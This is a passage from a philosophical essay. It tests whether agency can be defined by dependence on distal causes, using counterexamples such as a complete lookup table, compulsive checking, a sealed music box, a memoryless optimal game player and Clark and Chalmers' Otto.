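Their example is a choice between walking to work and taking the bus. Exercise is worth +5 and getting wet costs 10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, walking is worth

(0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3

If the chance falls to 20 per cent, someone with a model only has to change one number, and the same calculation gives +3. A table needs a separate entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals, and someone using it can only interpolate between existing entries when a case is missing.

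This is a good argument against any table that someone could build. But the imaginary table has no missing cases, and a definition has to cover it, as it had to cover the Swampman. A defender might accept that the machine is an agent. One who doesn't would naturally object that whoever compiled the table did all the choosing. This objection concerns the machine's origin, and it would also count against organisms whose responses came from natural selection. The remaining option is to require that the system itself work out what its actions would lead to. This requirement excludes the table, but on the basis of how the machine produces its outputs rather than how they depend on its past.

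Adlam and colleagues concede that the difference between modelling and looking up is a matter of degree, since even a system with a model relies heavily on similarities to earlier cases.

### When the past takes over

A man once left a pan on the stove and came home to a burnt kitchen. Twenty years later, he checks the stove fifteen times before he can leave the house, even though he sees each time that it is off and he wants to go. A neighbour glances at her stove once and leaves. The man's behaviour depends more on a remote experience than hers does, and less on what is in front of him, yet most people would say that he has less control over it. A defender of the criterion cannot set this case aside as they could the limp, because the man did learn something from the fire.

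The man is still an agent, so he is a counterexample to the idea that agency increases with dependence on distal causes, but not to a definition of what agents are. His case also shows that we cannot use the criterion to distinguish someone exercising agency from someone overcome by a past event.

The biologist Michael Levin, whose view Adlam and colleagues discuss, has suggested that a traumatic memory can count as an agent because it maintains itself in the brain despite the person's efforts to suppress it. That would explain the feeling of having an opponent in one's own head. But Adlam and colleagues consider self-maintenance far removed from the ability to compare options and choose.

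Requiring flexible use of the past handles this case well. The man has found the stove off thousands of times without changing what he does, while the neighbour would become more careful if she found hers on even once. Requiring a goal works less well, because the checking serves his own goal of avoiding another fire, even if the last fourteen checks add almost nothing.

Babcock and McShea would look at what controls the behaviour. They adopt Daniel Dennett's distinction between determining an outcome and controlling it. Someone who throws a pair of dice may determine how they land by the force and twist of her hand, but she can't control which numbers come up. A controls B only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. A system acts as an agent to the extent that what controls it lies inside it. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current with one who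 swims out to escape noisy children. Only the second moves away from the shore as an agent, because the wish for quiet that controls her movements is part of her.

This explains why it isn't enough for a remote event to push a system around, but it doesn't explain the compulsion. A fear inside the man's head sends him back to the stove and controls his movements very reliably, so by this test he resembles the second swimmer. To say that he resembles the first, one would have to hold that the fear is not really his, perhaps because he wishes he were free of it. In that case, the difference depends on his attitude to his motives, not on their location or age.

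### A system with no contact

Taken literally, "causal disconnectedness" suggests that a system with no links to its surroundings would be the best agent. A system that has never had any links fails the stronger test, because no earlier surroundings can have affected it. But a system can lose its links later. Suppose someone chooses a tune on a clockwork music box, winds it up and seals it in a vault. The tune it plays depends on that earlier choice, and nothing now happening in the vault affects it.

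López-Díaz and Gershenson examine what contact with the environment contributes by removing parts of a model. They start from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's picture of a cell as a system of fabrication and assembly that makes all its own enzymes and other working components. They add a path from external signals to internal signals to responses, and the model then represents what they call robust primitive agency. When they delete the path, the system still makes and maintains itself, so it remains autonomous. But they deny that it is fully an agent, because it can no longer adjust how it interacts with its environment based on what might happen.

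Deleting arrows from a diagram produces this verdict, which follows directly from the definition because the definition makes adjusting to the environment part of agency. The verdict makes a common intuition precise but is not independent evidence for it.

Babcock and McShea have the opposite intuition. A dung beetle uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to walk in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal its ball. If an experimenter covers its eyes, it wanders aimlessly. Babcock and McShea say the beetle then has more agency, because everything that directs it is inside its body. For the same reason, they say a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, even though it eventually starves there. They accept this consequence and argue that organisms do best by giving up some agency to make use of their surroundings. Their view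 also gives a hurricane a little agency, since the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the eye wall within it.

A woman floating in a dark, silent tank plans dinner and hums a song she learned at school. Her surroundings contribute almost nothing to what she does, yet she seems as much an agent as ever. She would still sit up if someone called her name. Sealing the music box, however, removed both the stimuli and its ability to respond to them. A defender of the criterion can therefore require that a system still be able to respond to its surroundings when they matter. This requirement excludes the music box and keeps the woman, but it makes agency depend on being connected to the present in the right way as well as on being partly independent of it.

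### A perfect player with no memory

Adding conditions can only narrow what the criterion counts as an agent, so it cannot fix a criterion that already excludes some agents. A well-known mathematical result suggests that this one might.

A Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice. At each step the world is in some state s, the decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Given s and a, earlier states and actions don't affect this probability. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, may use the entire history.

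If there are finitely many states and actions and the decision-maker can see the state, there is always a policy that looks only at the present state and does at least as well as any other policy, wherever the process starts. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) includes a proof in three steps. For any policy that uses the history, there is another that uses only the present state and the time, and does equally well from a given start. The value of the best possible play from each state then satisfies the equation

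V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

which has exactly one solution. Finally, always taking an action that achieves this maximum earns the best possible value, and the rule for doing so mentions only s. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) describes a computer-checked proof that, among policies of this memoryless kind, a finite process always has a best one.

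In a small example game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The opponent chooses at random. Winning now is worth 1, and each turn's delay multiplies the value by 0.9.

| Matches left | Value of taking one | Value of taking two | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not possible | One |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Two |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 | One |
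| 4 | 0.90 | 0.45 | One |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Two |

With five matches left, for example, taking one leaves four. The opponent then leaves three or two, which are worth 0.45 and 1 to the player, so taking one is worth 0.9 × (0.45 + 1) / 2, or about 0.65. Taking two leaves three, and the player wins on the next turn whatever the opponent does.

The best move in the game depends only on how many matches are left. With four on the table, the player should take one, regardless of earlier moves. A program that uses built-in rules to work out the best move afresh each turn scores 0 on both tests of causal disconnectedness. Yet it models the game, compares the consequences of its possible moves and chooses the best one, as Adlam and colleagues require of an agent.

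A person who plays like this still passes the distal criterion, since she had to learn the rules at some point. The counterexample therefore needs a player that never learned anything, and a defender of the criterion can deny that such a player is an agent. The theorem doesn't refute that denial, but the defender can't justify it by saying that the player chooses badly because it lacks memory, since no memory could improve its choices.

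A better reply is that the theorem describes an unusual situation. If a cloth covers the pile after the first look and the player hears only how many matches the opponent takes each time, the same announcement calls for different moves at different points in the game, so the player has to keep count. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that one fixed rule can be best for every state of the world at once when the decision-maker sees the whole state, but that this generally fails when it sees only part of the state. Memory can also help in a fully visible world if the number of possible states is uncountably infinite, according to a theorem by Donald Ornstein that Peerzada (2024) discusses in *Positive Dynamic Programming*.

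Animals see only part of their world, so most of them have a use for memory. This explains well why agents usually respond to distal causes, and it supports treating such responsiveness as a common sign of agency. But on this explanation, memory is a way to cope with hidden information, so an agent in a fully visible world could do without it.

### Jumping clear of a car

A woman steps off the kerb, sees a car almost on top of her and leaps back. The sight of the car determines what she does, and she had no plan to leap. A defender of the criterion can reply that it requires only some of a system's actions to depend on distal causes. Many of the woman's other actions do, so she counts as an agent. This reply is better than saying that she is responding to what she has learned about cars, since most people would dodge any large object rushing at them.

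This leaves the leap itself unexplained, which is no problem if the leap is a reflex like a blink. But she might twist in mid-leap to avoid a cyclist, and Frankfurt thought that this kind of guidance made a movement an action. If it makes the leap an action, a movement can be an action without the help of any distal cause. An animal that did nothing but respond to food and predators in this guided way would be a direct counterexample. The robots without memory come close, though people are less confident that a robot is an agent.

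### Which condition does the work?

The following table shows the result of adding each repair to the distal criterion. In the second column, "own goal" means a goal that comes from the system's need to maintain itself. The third column applies Babcock and McShea's account to cases they do not discuss, so it is only a plausible extension of their view.

| Case | Flexible use of the past | Service to an own goal | Control from within |
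|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Excluded | Excluded | Perhaps included, to a tiny degree |
| Alarm clock | Excluded | Excluded | Included, to a low degree |
| Complete lookup table | Included | Excluded | Included, to a low degree |
| Compulsive checking | Excluded | Mostly included | Included |
| Sealed music box | Excluded | Excluded | Included, to a low degree |
| Perfect player with no memory | Still excluded | Still excluded | Still excluded |

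We can test whether an added condition is what really defines agency by dropping the requirement about distal causes and seeing which cases are classified differently. If an agent only has to pursue a goal of its own, the magnet, the clock and the music box are still excluded because they have no goals, and the woman with the umbrella is still included. The requirement about distal causes makes a difference only for systems that pursue their own goals without using their past, such as a newly hatched turtle, and it is least convincing in those cases. The same problem arises if the added condition is control from within.

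Flexible use of the past is different, because the past is part of the condition. Responsiveness to distal causes helps a system meet this condition, but only by letting it learn what its actions lead to, so it no longer matters how remote the causes are.

Treating agency as a matter of degree makes borderline cases such as the bacterium easier to accept, but it requires a good scale. Ranking things by the age of the causes would put an ancient rock above a person, and ranking them by the strength of the causes' influence would put the man at his stove above his neighbour. Babcock and McShea instead count the levels and systems of control inside a thing. A bacterium has few. A dung beetle has more, with separate systems for holding its course, getting round obstacles and following smells, and a human being has more still. This order is sensible, but it gives memory no special place. López-Díaz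 and Gershenson doubt that there is a single scale. They rank one organisation above another only if it keeps all the other's relations and adds some, which leaves many pairs unranked.

### The plan in the notebook

All these verdicts assume that we know what belongs to the system. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) describes two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. A third man, Twin Otto, is just like Otto inside the skin, but he wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he goes there instead.

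Suppose Otto has also written down a plan to go on Thursday. As with the shopper's list, his walk fails the stronger test if the page counts as a stimulus and passes if it counts as part of his internal state. Otto probably counts as an agent either way, since he has to know that the notebook is his and how to use it.

Clark and Chalmers defend the wider boundary because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and its contents are reliably available when he needs them. The proposal can therefore choose a boundary by including whatever the system can count on having and regularly uses to guide what it does. This includes Otto's notebook but not a street sign. Some cases will be unclear, such as a notebook that he leaves at home every other day, but the choice is not arbitrary.

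However, Clark and Chalmers include the notebook because of what it does now. They contrast it with the remote causes in another philosophical debate. Suppose a man has a physical duplicate on a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. The two men may mean different things by "water" because their histories differ, but they move in exactly the same way. Clark and Chalmers conclude that such remote, historical features do not drive what either man does at the moment. The proposal can accept this, since the forecast left a trace in the woman's brain that is still there when she acts.

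### Is agency in the eye of the observer?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the boundary problem to every part of agency. The paper uses four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. It argues that each condition requires a choice that the system does not settle. For example, whether something is the source of its action depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.

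Deciding which systems have goals is no easier. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone does not rule these out, because a system that values every outcome equally could behave in any way. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. The perfect player adapts its moves to the pile, taking one match from a pile of four and two from a pile of five, but it always follows the same rule.

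The paper concludes that agency exists only relative to a frame, meaning a set of such choices. The reasoning has a gap, because the overall verdict on a system may hardly vary even if each condition is met on some frames and failed on others. A rock might fail at least one condition on every sensible frame, and the woman with the umbrella might meet all four on nearly every one. The paper leaves open which principles for choosing frames are defensible, though it mentions Dennett's suggestion that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it.

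The counterexamples only partly undermine the distal criterion. A defender can say that a system is an agent relative to a boundary and a length of the present, just as a train passenger is moving relative to the ground but not to the train. Once the observer has fixed both, the two tests give definite answers. But the criterion then can't be used to determine whether something is an agent without qualification, which is what most people want from a definition.

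In the 2026 post *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ_Beard doubts that there is anything for a definition of agency to capture. A natural kind here is a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests. It should either have a clear boundary or rest on a clear property that everything has to some extent, and SJ_Beard thinks agency does neither. The argument follows Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, on which questions about whether someone is the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. Similarly, questions about a system's agency are really questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them. On this view, the word "agency" is a convenient summary that works well between humans but may mislead when people apply it to other systems, such as AI.

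One reply is that the standard is too strict. Many biological categories have unclear boundaries and still support good explanations, and some philosophers count any category that scientists find useful as a natural kind. SJ_Beard largely anticipates this reply by conceding that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, because which boundaries seem clear depends partly on our interests.

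The counterexamples give SJ_Beard's view some support, since case after case has some of flexibility, goals, internal control and memory without the others. They do not establish it, because a better definition might still combine these properties in a way that fits the clear cases. If SJ_Beard is right, the distal criterion fails as a definition for the same reason that every rival does. But an experimenter could still establish whether the woman's choice depends on the morning's forecast without first deciding whether to call her an agent, and this would still be one of the facts that people summarise with the word "agency".
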